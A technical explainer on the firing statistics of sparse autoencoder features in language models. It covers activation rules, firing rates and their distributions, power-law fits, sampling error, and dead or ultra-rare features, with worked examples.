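# Firing Statistics of Sparse Autoencoder Features: How Often, in How Many Sequences and Where Features Fire

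## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and when it counts as firing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model, which are long vectors of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites each vector as a short list of active features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or one sense of a word. SAEs are a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

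Firing statistics describe when features are active. The best known is the firing rate, the share of tokens on which a feature fires. Others measure the share of texts in which it fires, how long it stays active without a break, where in the text it fires, and how its firings are split between a user's prompt and the model's reply. Researchers can compute all of these from one table of zeros and ones, but each entry depends on which of several rules they use to decide what counts as active. The same vector can produce a firing under one rule and none under another.

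### From tokens to features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

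Attention layers copy information from one token's residual stream into another's, so the vector at a token holds more than the token's identity. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the vector at a given layer as encoding everything the model has computed about the current token up to that layer. A feature can therefore fire on a comma because of a word fifty tokens back.

An SAE takes one such vector $x$, with $n$ numbers, and applies two steps:

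$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix and adds a bias to get $M$ numbers, called pre-activations, then applies the function $\sigma$, which sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a fixed direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. $M$ is the width of the SAE and is much larger than $n$.

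A feature is one of the $M$ entries of $f(x)$, together with its row in the encoder and its column in the decoder. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) prefers the word "latent" for these learned directions, to distinguish them from the concepts that the language model itself may represent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) also uses "latent" for an entry of the hidden layer. The older word "feature" is still common. An entry need not mean anything to a human reader.

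An SAE is trained to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, usually by minimising the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that reconstruction becomes trivial when as many features are active as the vector has dimensions. Every SAE therefore also has a sparsity constraint. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of non-zero entries in $f(x)$, averaged over tokens.

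The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection for the Qwen models, have widths from about 32,000 to 128,000 and an L0 of 50 or 100. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with widths from about 16,000 to a million and target L0 values between 10 and 150. Both collections offer more than one L0 for the same model, because a lower L0 gives a shorter list of active features but a worse reconstruction. Firing statistics are therefore specific to one SAE, and another SAE on the same layer with a different L0 will have different statistics.

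### How each activation rule settles what is active

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) states the usual convention that feature $i$ is active on $x$ if $f_i(x) > 0$. "Firing" means being active in this sense, so the activation function $\sigma$ determines whether a feature fires.

Early SAEs for language models used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A feature therefore fires whenever its pre-activation is above zero. Sparsity comes from a term in the training loss, $\lambda \|f(x)\|_1$, which sums the sizes of all the activations and multiplies the sum by a coefficient $\lambda$. Researchers penalise this sum (the L1 norm) because the number of active features, which they want to keep low, provides no gradient to train on. The penalty applies only during training. Afterwards, the learned weights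 and biases alone determine which inputs make a feature fire.

The L1 penalty shrinks every activation towards zero, which harms the reconstruction. ReLU has a defect that is worse for counting firings, because it can make a feature fire when its concept is absent. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gives the example of a feature whose pre-activation is high when the concept is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. ReLU lets the low positive values through as false positives. A lower bias would remove them but would also reduce the true activations. A firing count gives a faint false positive the same weight as a strong, correct activation, so the statistics of a ReLU SAE can include many false positives.

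Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals $k$. (Their code also applies a ReLU, which could leave fewer than $k$, but they report that the $k$ largest values are almost always positive.) They also found signs that TopK features have fewer spurious firings than ReLU features. They explained each feature with short token patterns and checked how well the patterns predicted its firings. For TopK, the patterns caught a share of the firings more than 1.5 times as large as for ReLU, with over 0.9 times the precision.

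Under TopK, however, whether a feature fires also depends on the pre-activations of the other features. A feature with a pre-activation of 2 fires on a token where fewer than $k$ other features exceed 2, but not on a token where $k$ or more do. TopK also selects $k$ features on every token, even when there is little to represent, so some features fire only because the rule requires $k$ firings.

JumpReLU, the subject of *Jumping Ahead*, goes back to an absolute test but moves the bar. Each feature has its own positive threshold $\theta_i$, and it fires when its pre-activation exceeds that threshold; above the threshold the value passes through unchanged. Training penalises L0 directly. The obstacle is that a tiny change in $\theta_i$ usually changes no firing at all, so the loss on any given batch has zero slope with respect to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get round it by estimating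 the slope of the expected loss from pre-activations that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. The slope they derive is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i(x) \mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation, $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and $I_i$ measures how much the squared error would grow if a feature right at its threshold dropped out. The slope is zero when the average of $I_i$ equals $\lambda$. A well-trained threshold should therefore lie where one more firing lowers the reconstruction error by as much as it raises the penalty. Nothing in that condition refers to whether the concept is present in the text as a human reader would judge it. A missing firing may only mean that the feature would have improved the reconstruction too little.

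Training choices can shape the statistics still more directly. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the plain L0 penalty with a quadratic one centred on a target L0, and added a second penalty on features that fire very often. A low count of such features in that suite therefore partly reflects the loss function.

Users of public SAEs are most likely to encounter the JumpReLU and TopK rules. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope under TopK, and both Gemma Scope releases and its own Qwen3 SAEs under JumpReLU.

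### BatchTopK and the other tokens in the batch

Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK, which relaxes TopK's quota of $k$ activations per token. It pools the activations of all $n$ tokens in a batch and keeps the $n \times k$ largest, so the average stays at $k$ per token while individual tokens can have more or fewer. In one of their trained models, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. A cluster at the low end came from the BOS token, which marks the beginning of a sequence.

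As a side effect of the pooling, whether a feature fires on a token can depend on the other tokens in the batch. Suppose $k = 1$ and the batch holds two tokens, so the two highest activations are kept. On the first token, feature P has a pre-activation of 5 and feature Q has one of 3. If the highest pre-activation on the second token is 2, the 5 and 3 are kept, and both P and Q fire on the first token. If the second token instead has pre-activations of 6 and 4, the 6 and 5 are kept, and Q no longer fires on the first token, even though that token, its context and its activation vector are unchanged.

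The cut-off should move little from one batch to the next if the batches are large and varied (Bussmann and colleagues trained with 4,096 tokens per batch), but it could move a good deal if they are small or if a single document fills one. Either way, the record of when a feature fires would depend on which texts happened to share a batch.

Bussmann and colleagues remove the dependence on the batch at inference, when the trained SAE processes new text. They take the smallest surviving activation in each of a number of batches and use the average as a single threshold for every feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the same switch to a global threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also makes this switch and calls the thresholded form equivalent to the batch selection, but the equivalence is only approximate. The two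 agree on activations well clear of the cut-off but can disagree about individual tokens near it, so a feature whose activations tend to lie near the cut-off may have a different firing rate.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, instead calibrates a separate threshold for each feature. The paper proposes a way to train SAEs whose features blend fewer concepts, and tests it partly by counting how often pairs of features fire on the same token, which requires reproducible firing decisions. Using 5 million tokens, Levinson sets each feature's threshold $\theta_i$ so that the share of tokens on which its pre-activation exceeds $\theta_i$ matches, as closely as possible, the share on which it fires under BatchTopK. For example, if a feature fired on 5,000 of these tokens, its threshold goes just below its 5,000th-highest pre-activation. The feature then fires on a token if and only if its pre-activation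 there exceeds $\theta_i$, whatever else is in the batch. With these thresholds fixed, Levinson counted firings over 35 million tokens for SAEs with 20,480 features on GPT-2 large.

Levinson calls this an equal-error-rate criterion. When the two rates match, the threshold adds as many firings as it drops. This preserves how often each feature fires on the calibration text, but the firings may fall on different tokens. The threshold is also rough for rare features, because a feature that fires once in a million tokens fires only about five times in the calibration text.

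### The firing record and how to collect it

Once the rule is absolute, or the thresholds are, the firing record follows. It has one entry for each feature $i$, sequence $s$ and position $t$:

$$a_{i,s,t} = 1 \ \text{if feature } i \text{ fires at position } t \text{ of sequence } s, \qquad a_{i,s,t} = 0 \ \text{otherwise}$$

In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues distinguish between two roles of an encoder's output, detecting which features are active and estimating how strongly. The record keeps only the first, so a barely positive activation and an enormous one both become a 1.

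Collecting the statistics takes a single pass over the text:

1. Run the language model on a sequence and take the vector at the SAE's layer for every token, in the original order. A stream of SAE training data will not do, because training pipelines shuffle it; Lieberum and colleagues mixed theirs in buckets of about a million activations, and that destroys both runs and positions.
2. Prepare each vector in the way the SAE expects. The Gemma Scope SAEs need no preparation. Those that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 need the mean of the vector's coordinates subtracted and its length scaled to one.
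3. Encode the vector and apply the activation rule, with calibrated thresholds if the SAE used BatchTopK.
4. Skip padding tokens, which only fill short sequences up to a common length, and the BOS token, whose unusual activations would distort the counts. The language model still processes the BOS token; only the counting leaves it out.
5. Update a small set of counters for each feature, then move on to the next sequence.

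The masking in step 4 follows common practice. Lieberum and colleagues excluded start, end and padding tokens in training and when computing their metrics on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope exclude the same tokens. Firing counts that include these tokens are not comparable with counts that exclude them.

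In step 5, the program keeps several counters for each feature. One increases at every firing, and another increases only at the feature's first firing in each sequence. A histogram records the positions of the firings. For run lengths, a temporary counter grows while the feature keeps firing. When the feature stops or the sequence ends, the program enters the length in a second histogram and resets the counter to zero. Two more counters track firings on prompt tokens and on generated tokens, so the program must record where the prompt ends in each sequence. It must also count the unmasked tokens in total, at each position, and on each side of the prompt boundary, to use as denominators for the later rates.

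The same pass can also process text that the model generated. The model computes its activations at each token only from that token and the ones before it, so running the finished transcript through the model reproduces the activations it had while generating the text, up to small numerical differences.

People rarely store the full record, mostly because of its size. An SAE with 131,072 features needs 16 kilobytes per token at one bit per entry. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on 8 billion tokens, for which the record would take about 120 tebibytes per SAE. That is slightly more than the 100 or so that they report for the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B at one site. Listing only the features that fire takes far less space. At an L0 of 100 and four bytes per firing, the same text takes about 3 tebibytes, and a sample of a few tens of millions of tokens fits on a laptop. The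 counters are even smaller, since a hundred numbers per feature take roughly 100 megabytes, however long the text.

Counters alone can't be used to answer new questions later, such as which features fired together or how a stricter threshold would have changed the counts. Levinson had to tally co-occurrence separately for some 209 million pairs of features. For a sample of moderate size, it is probably better to keep the sparse list.

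### A small example

An invented record, small enough to check by hand, will serve for the calculations in later sections. It has four sequences of ten tokens each, with BOS and padding already removed. In every sequence, positions 1 to 6 belong to the prompt and the model generated positions 7 to 10. There are four features:

- Feature A fires at positions 3 to 10 of sequence 1 and nowhere else.
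- Feature B fires at positions 2 and 9 of every sequence.
- Feature C fires at positions 1 and 2 of every sequence.
- Feature D fires once, at position 5 of sequence 2.

Each cell below shows the ten positions of one sequence in order, with a bar at the boundary between prompt and generated text.

| Feature | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 | Sequence 3 | Sequence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 001111 / 1111 | 000000 / 0000 | 000000 / 0000 | 000000 / 0000 |
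| B | 010000 / 0010 | 010000 / 0010 | 010000 / 0010 | 010000 / 0010 |
| C | 110000 / 0000 | 110000 / 0000 | 110000 / 0000 | 110000 / 0000 |
| D | 000000 / 0000 | 000010 / 0000 | 000000 / 0000 | 000000 / 0000 |

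## How often features fire: the firing rate and its distribution

The firing rate of a feature is the number of its firings divided by the number of tokens counted:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s,t} a_{i,s,t}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of unmasked tokens in all the sequences. The example record has $N = 40$. Features A, B and C each fire eight times, so each has a rate of 0.20. Feature D fires once and has a rate of 0.025.

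A fires in one long run in a single text, while B and C fire at fixed places in every text. All three still have the same firing rate, because the rate depends only on the total number of firings.

Many papers call the firing rate "activation density" or "activation frequency", and their definitions differ slightly. For example, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts an activation only if its size reaches a fixed value $\epsilon$, so a higher $\epsilon$ gives a lower or equal rate.

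### Why the average rate equals L0 divided by width

Adding up the rates of all $M$ features gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s,t}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_{i,s,t}\Big) = L_0$$

because the sum in brackets counts the features that fire on one token, and its average is L0. In the example there are 25 firings on 40 tokens, so L0 is 0.625, which is also 3 × 0.20 + 0.025. Dividing by $M$ gives the mean firing rate, $L_0/M$. This holds for any SAE on any text, as long as L0 and the rates come from the same tokens.

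With an L0 of 50, the mean rate is 0.0015 at a width of 32,768 (about one firing in 655 tokens) and 0.0004 at 131,072 (one in 2,621). He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained SAEs of both widths on Llama-3.1-8B with $k$ fixed at 50. They found that the firing frequencies of the wider SAEs shift towards lower values, and they gave this same explanation. The identity fixes only the mean, which would also fall fourfold if the extra 98,304 features never fired and the others kept their rates. A shift of the whole distribution means that the wider SAE spreads its firings over many more features.

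Any fixed cut-off for "rare" or "frequent" therefore means something different at each width. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for editing a text so that a chosen feature fires, adjusts for this by setting the low-density limit at 0.1% of tokens for Gemma Scope SAEs and 0.012% for Llama Scope SAEs with 131,072 features. The high-density limits are 0.5% and 0.061%. The Gemma Scope limits are about eight times higher, which is roughly the ratio of 131,072 to 16,384, a common Gemma Scope width. Scaling the limits by width alone is right only if the SAEs have similar L0 values.

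The identity can also be used to check counting code. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports a mean activation fraction that matches 32/4,096, or about 0.0078, for an SAE with $k = 32$ and 4,096 features. A strict TopK rule allows no other value, so the match is not evidence about the features themselves. The same arithmetic can show that an SAE is hardly sparse. The most extreme case in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* is a JumpReLU SAE on a Pythia model, in which 10.18% of the features fire more than 90% of the time. Those features alone put L0 above 9% of the width, which would be about 1,500 active features per token at a width of 16,384.

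### How to read the two usual plots

Firing rates within one SAE differ by factors of thousands, so a histogram with a linear axis would put nearly every feature in the first bar. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of the rate. Each bar then covers the same ratio of highest to lowest rate, and its height shows the number of features in that range, not how many times they fire.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) published the numbers behind such a histogram in *Position*. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They then matched features between independent training runs, grouped them by firing frequency, and measured the cosine similarity between the matched features.

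| Firings per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Most features are in the middle row, firing between once in 18,000 tokens and once in 830. The 33 features in the last row produce at least six times as many firings as the 2,669 in the first two rows combined. The rows leave out 121 of the 16,384 features, presumably because those never fired and zero has no logarithm. Any log histogram must either drop such features or give them a separate bar, so it is worth checking which a plot does. The similarity column shows that a rare feature from one training run often has no close counterpart in another, so the rates on the left side of the plot may describe features that a second run would not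 reproduce.

A rank-frequency plot shows the same information in another form. The features are in order from the most to the least frequent, with rank on the horizontal axis and rate on the vertical, both logarithmic. If the rates follow a power law,

$$r_{(i)} = C\, i^{-\alpha}$$

where $r_{(i)}$ is the rate at rank $i$, the points lie on a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Zipf's law for words is the case where $\alpha$ is about 1, so that the tenth most common word is a tenth as common as the first.

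A feature's rank is the number of features that fire at least as often, so a rank-frequency curve can be converted into a histogram of firing rates, and vice versa. Under a power law with $\alpha = 1$, lowering the rate threshold tenfold includes ten times as many features, and the histogram's bars keep growing to the left until they stop abruptly. Song and colleagues' histogram has a hump instead. Adding up its rows from the bottom gives points on the SAE's rank-frequency curve, which steepens throughout, with slopes of about −0.7 between ranks 33 and 3,581, −2.3 between ranks 3,581 and 13,594, and −18 between ranks 13,594 and 16,136.

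### What power-law fits establish

Even so, several researchers have fitted straight lines to such curves. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) asked whether a large SAE can be cut down to its most important features. They trained TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with widths of about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 and $k$ of 64, 128 and 256 respectively. The ratio of $k$ to width is constant, so all three SAEs have a mean firing rate of 0.0039 and width alone does not shift the curves. On 100,000 unseen tokens, a linear regression of log frequency on log rank gave exponents from −1.00 to −1.20, with $R^2$ between 0.868 and 0.887. Peter and Søgaard describe the power law as approximate and confined to the central region, since frequency falls sharply in the tail, but they consider it strong evidence for a "Dictionary Power Law Hypothesis".

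The $R^2$ values support a power law less strongly than they appear to. Sorting the features by rate guarantees a falling curve, and a straight line captures much of the variation in any falling curve. If the logarithms of the rates followed a bell curve, the rates would not follow a power law, but a line through all the ranks would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.82, however wide the bell curve. The regression also gives every feature equal weight, and half of all features lie in the last factor of two in rank. The slope therefore depends heavily on the rare features, where the power law fits worst.

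Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much closer fit for the open-source SAEs of Gao and colleagues. A Zipf curve fits the whole distribution with an $R^2$ of 0.982, and ranks 100 to 20,000 with 0.996. The formula has an offset $\beta$:

$$r_{(i)} \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

For activations the size of GPT-2's, Ayonrinde estimates $\alpha \approx 1.0$ and $\beta \approx 6.8$. With the offset $\beta$, the second most frequent feature would fire 89% as often as the first, rather than half as often. By rank 1,000, the offset changes the formula's value by less than 1%.

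The distribution must flatten somewhat at the top because no feature can fire more than once per token. In an SAE with $k = 64$ and 16,384 features, a pure power law with exponent 1 would need the $i$-th most frequent feature to have a rate of about $6.2/i$ for the rates to sum to 64, and the first six features would have rates above 1.

Ayonrinde also found a large departure from the curve at the other end, beyond about rank 20,000, and attributes it to training. A feature that seldom fires gets few gradient updates, so it becomes less useful and fires still less, until it dies. Ayonrinde calls a feature "dying" if it is among the least frequent quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts, and adds a loss term to revive such features. Song and colleagues treat a steep tail as a property of the data. In one of their synthetic datasets, the frequencies of groups of concepts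 follow a Zipf-like law with exponent 1.05 up to rank 40,000, then fall with an exponent of 30. Both explanations lead to the same shape, so a fitted curve cannot show which is right. Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAEs cannot show this either, because they give each feature a quota of firings taken from a Zipf curve and so follow that curve by construction.

The fits show that a few features fire far more often than most, and that a slope near −1 can be a fair summary of the middle of the curve. They do not explain how the rates arise. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026), which draws on dozens of datasets from different fields, derives Zipf's law from ranking alone when the underlying frequencies have a heavy-tailed distribution, and many different processes can produce such a distribution.

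The exponent also varies with the data. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) uses SAE features of images as words in a search engine, and fits the share of images in which each feature fires. With one SAE configuration, the exponents range from 1.20 to 2.32 across seven image datasets. These exponents come from counts per image, so they are not directly comparable with those for rates per token.

Treating the firing rates of SAE features as the frequencies of concepts in the language model is also risky. In another synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues gave groups of concepts Zipfian frequencies and trained SAEs too narrow to represent every concept. The number of SAE features representing each group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4. Common groups therefore had more than their proportional share of features, so the SAE's features were not an even sample of the concepts.

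This matters because other work builds on the power law. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) asks what happens when one concept can absorb many SAE features. It assumes that the $i$-th most common concept occurs with probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that spending $n$ SAE features on it reduces its error as $n^{-\beta}$ (these are not Ayonrinde's $\alpha$ and $\beta$). The best allocation is then

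$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, SAE features concentrate on the common concepts, and the number of concepts discovered grows only as width to the power $1/\gamma$. If $\alpha$ is smaller, that number grows in proportion to width. Peter and Søgaard's exponents would correspond to $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.2, if the firing rates of SAE features are a good proxy for those of concepts. A small error in the slope could therefore change which case applies.

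Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use the assumption to generate test data. Their benchmark has 16,384 artificial features whose true directions and firings are known, so it can score how well an SAE recovers them. The default firing probabilities are Zipfian because concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws, for which they cite Ayonrinde among others. But they set the exponent to 0.5, about half the fitted values, with probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005, so the rarest artificial feature fires about 500 times per million tokens. At least 2,669 features in Song and colleagues' SAE are rarer than that, most of them by a factor of ten or more, so the benchmark is probably a poor test of how well SAEs find very rare features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested lower probabilities and found broadly the same ranking of SAE types, but they multiplied all the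 probabilities by a common factor, which doesn't change the slope of the curve.

### Sampling error

A measured firing rate is an estimate, and its error depends on how many times the feature fired. If a feature fires $c$ times and the tokens are independent draws, the count has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{c}$, so the relative error of the rate is about $1/\sqrt{c}$. This is 10% for a hundred firings and 1% for ten thousand. Sampling more tokens reduces the error only by producing more firings.

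Observing 100 firings takes $100/r_i$ tokens, which is about 262,000 for a feature at the mean rate of the wider Llama Scope SAEs and 42 million for one that fires 2.4 times per million tokens. Sun and colleagues used 100 million tokens to compute the feature densities of the TopK SAEs they trained themselves. That is enough to estimate the rate of a feature that fires once per million tokens with an error of 10%.

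The error also distorts the plots. A feature with an expected count of one has a 37% chance of not firing at all and an 8% chance of firing three times or more. The left end of a histogram therefore reflects chance as well as real differences between features.

When the count $c$ is zero, $1/\sqrt{c}$ is undefined, but we can still put an upper bound on the rate. A feature with rate $r$ never fires on $N$ independent tokens with probability $(1-r)^N$, or roughly $e^{-rN}$. This probability falls to 5% when $rN = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is $3/N$, which statisticians call the rule of three. He et al. count a feature as inactive if it does not fire in 100,000 tokens. By this bound, its rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, about a thirteenth of the mean rate at their larger width. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports the share of features that never fire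 on 5,000 held-out tokens, where the bound is 6 in 10,000.

Both formulas underestimate the error for text, because firings cluster. A feature for legal language may fire dozens of times in one contract and never in the next hundred documents. Feature A in the example has eight firings, which would give a relative error of 35% if they were independent. But all eight belong to a single run, and a new sample of four sequences could easily contain no such run, or two. If firings come in independent clusters of equal size, the relative error is one over the square root of the number of clusters. With 400 firings in 25 runs of 16 tokens, the error is 20% instead of 5%. If the clusters vary in size, the error is larger. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), which measures how long features stay active, keeps only the 1,000 features at each layer that are active on the most tokens, because rarer ones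 have too few firing episodes for a stable average.

The same problem affects the rule of three. If 100,000 tokens come from 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, a silent feature has had only about 100 independent chances to appear, so it is safe to conclude only that it occurs in at most 3% of such documents. If it fires on 2% of the tokens in the documents where it occurs, its rate could be as high as 0.0006, twenty times the bound for independent tokens. Sampling a few tokens from each of many documents makes the tokens closer to independent. With whole documents, the error should be estimated by resampling sequences instead of tokens.

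### The rate depends on the corpus

More tokens reduce the sampling error but not the effect of the choice of text. If a corpus mixes several kinds of text, with a share $w_c$ of its tokens from kind $c$, then

$$r_i = \sum_c w_c\, r_i^{(c)}$$

where $r_i^{(c)}$ is the feature's rate on that kind alone. Take a feature that fires on 2% of tokens in program code and 0.01% in prose. In a corpus with 5% code its rate is 0.0011. In one with 50% code it is 0.010, about nine times higher, although the feature and its behaviour on each kind of text are the same.

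He and colleagues measured a shift of this sort across a whole SAE. They trained SAEs on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then ran them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. L0 rose from 50 to 55, and because the width did not change, the mean firing rate also rose by 10%. The new documents differed from the training data in source as well as length, so the result does not show which difference caused the rise.

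L0 could change only because He and colleagues replace the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training. An SAE that keeps exactly $k$ features on every token has the same mean firing rate on every corpus, so if one feature fires more often, others must fire less.

The mean can therefore stay steady while individual rates change a lot. He and colleagues also ran their residual-stream SAEs on about 4,000 chat histories, with activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama, and saw no significant increase in L0 except at the last layer. This is reassuring about overall sparsity, but the result would be the same if features for conversation fired much more often and features for encyclopedic prose much less often.

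A feature's firing rate can change greatly when only the activation vectors change. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applied an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, unaltered, to other layers of the model on the same tokens. One feature fired on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 and 84–99% at layer 10. This is an extreme case, since the SAE's reconstruction error at layer 10 was larger than the variance of the activations. Changing the corpus also changes the vectors that the encoder receives, though usually by much less.

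A published rate is therefore hard to use without knowing which corpus it was measured on. Sun and colleagues trained their own SAEs on OpenWebText but measured densities on C4, a different collection of web text, and took the densities for Gemma Scope from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. They call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. A feature that fires on 9% of tokens in one of these corpora and 11% in another would be dense only in the second.

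## Features that never fire, hardly fire, or fire almost all the time

Researchers often regard features at the two ends of the firing-rate distribution as waste. A dead feature takes up memory and computing time but never fires, so it contributes nothing. A dense feature fires on so many tokens (usually defined as more than a tenth) that any single firing provides little information. Both labels depend on a cut-off, and each covers quite different kinds of features.

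### How many tokens make a feature dead

No finite sample can show that a feature never fires, so any definition of "dead" must specify how many tokens to check. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, a convention they took from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama Scope checks only 100,000 tokens and considers about 10% inactive features satisfactory, noting that this figure includes ultra-rare features as well as training failures.

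A feature that fires once in 50,000 tokens should fire twice in 100,000. If the tokens are independent, it looks dead with probability $e^{-rN} = e^{-2}$, or about 14%. The two budgets give very different answers for rare features:

| True firing rate | Chance of looking dead in 100,000 tokens | Chance of looking dead in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 14% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 0.005% |
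| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 37% |

Song and colleagues' histogram gives an idea of how many features this affects. If the features in each row are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, roughly a thousand of the 16,384 features, or 6 to 7%, would not fire in a test on 100,000 tokens. Only 121 features are missing from the histogram, so most of the features that seem inactive in a test of such an SAE would be alive but fire rarely.

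The token budget also has to grow with the SAE's width. In an SAE with 16 million features and an L0 of 100, a feature fires on average about 6 times per million tokens, and a feature with that firing rate has a 54% chance of not firing at all in 100,000 tokens.

Clustering raises all these chances. Feature A in the example record is dense, but it would look dead in a sample containing only sequences 2 to 4.

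### Why features die and how training revives them

A feature learns only from the tokens on which it fires. Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error, $d_i$ for the feature's decoder column and $w_i$ for its encoder row. The gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i(x)\, e \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} -2\,(d_i \cdot e)\, x & \text{if feature } i \text{ fires} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

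A feature's encoder and decoder weights get no gradient from tokens on which it doesn't fire. If it fires on no training tokens, those weights get no gradient at all, and only a change elsewhere in the SAE can make it fire again.

An L1 penalty can make a feature stop firing, because it lowers the pre-activation of every feature that fires, and nothing offsets this for a feature that does little for the reconstruction. TopK has no such penalty, but a feature whose pre-activations never reach the top $k$ gets no gradient. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that a language model's activation vectors cluster around a dominant mean direction, and that encoder rows are nearly at right angles to it. A feature whose row leaned strongly towards the mean would fire on nearly every token. By the same reasoning, it would fire on almost none if its row leaned away, so a modest rotation of the row could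 also make a feature stop firing.

Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died. They use two remedies. They start each encoder row as a copy of the feature's decoder column, so that from the beginning the feature responds to the same direction that it writes. They also add an auxiliary loss, in which dead features try to reconstruct what the live ones have missed:

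$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of the error $e$ that uses only the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead features with the largest pre-activations. These features contribute to $\hat{e}$ without having to be among the top $k$ of all features, so they receive gradients again. Training then turns their decoder columns towards what the main reconstruction misses, and their encoder rows towards the tokens where it is missing. Some of these features become alive again because they reach the ordinary top $k$. With both remedies, only 7% of the features were dead in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. In an earlier Anthropic SAE with 34 million features, only 12 million were alive.

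He et al. train without an auxiliary loss. When they held $k$, the number of active features per token, at 50 from the start, some features did not fire until halfway through training. They therefore start $k$ at 4,096, the size of the activation vector, and reduce it to 50 over the first tenth of the training steps. This gives every feature many chances to fire and learn before $k$ becomes small.

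A low dead count does not mean that the live features are useful. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes feature sharding, in which two features have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. In one SAE, for example, a feature that fires on "they" and another that fires on "he" and "she" have decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.76. Sharding turns spare features into live ones without adding new directions, so a training objective that penalises dead features may encourage it.

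### The ultra-rare cluster of 2023

Some early SAEs had a large group of features that were almost dead. The best-known case is an SAE trained in 2023 to replicate Anthropic's results on a one-layer language model. About 60% of its features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and they formed a separate hump in the histogram of firing rates. Their encoder rows were nearly identical, and 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95% of the group fired at once. Removing the whole group lowered the SAE's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

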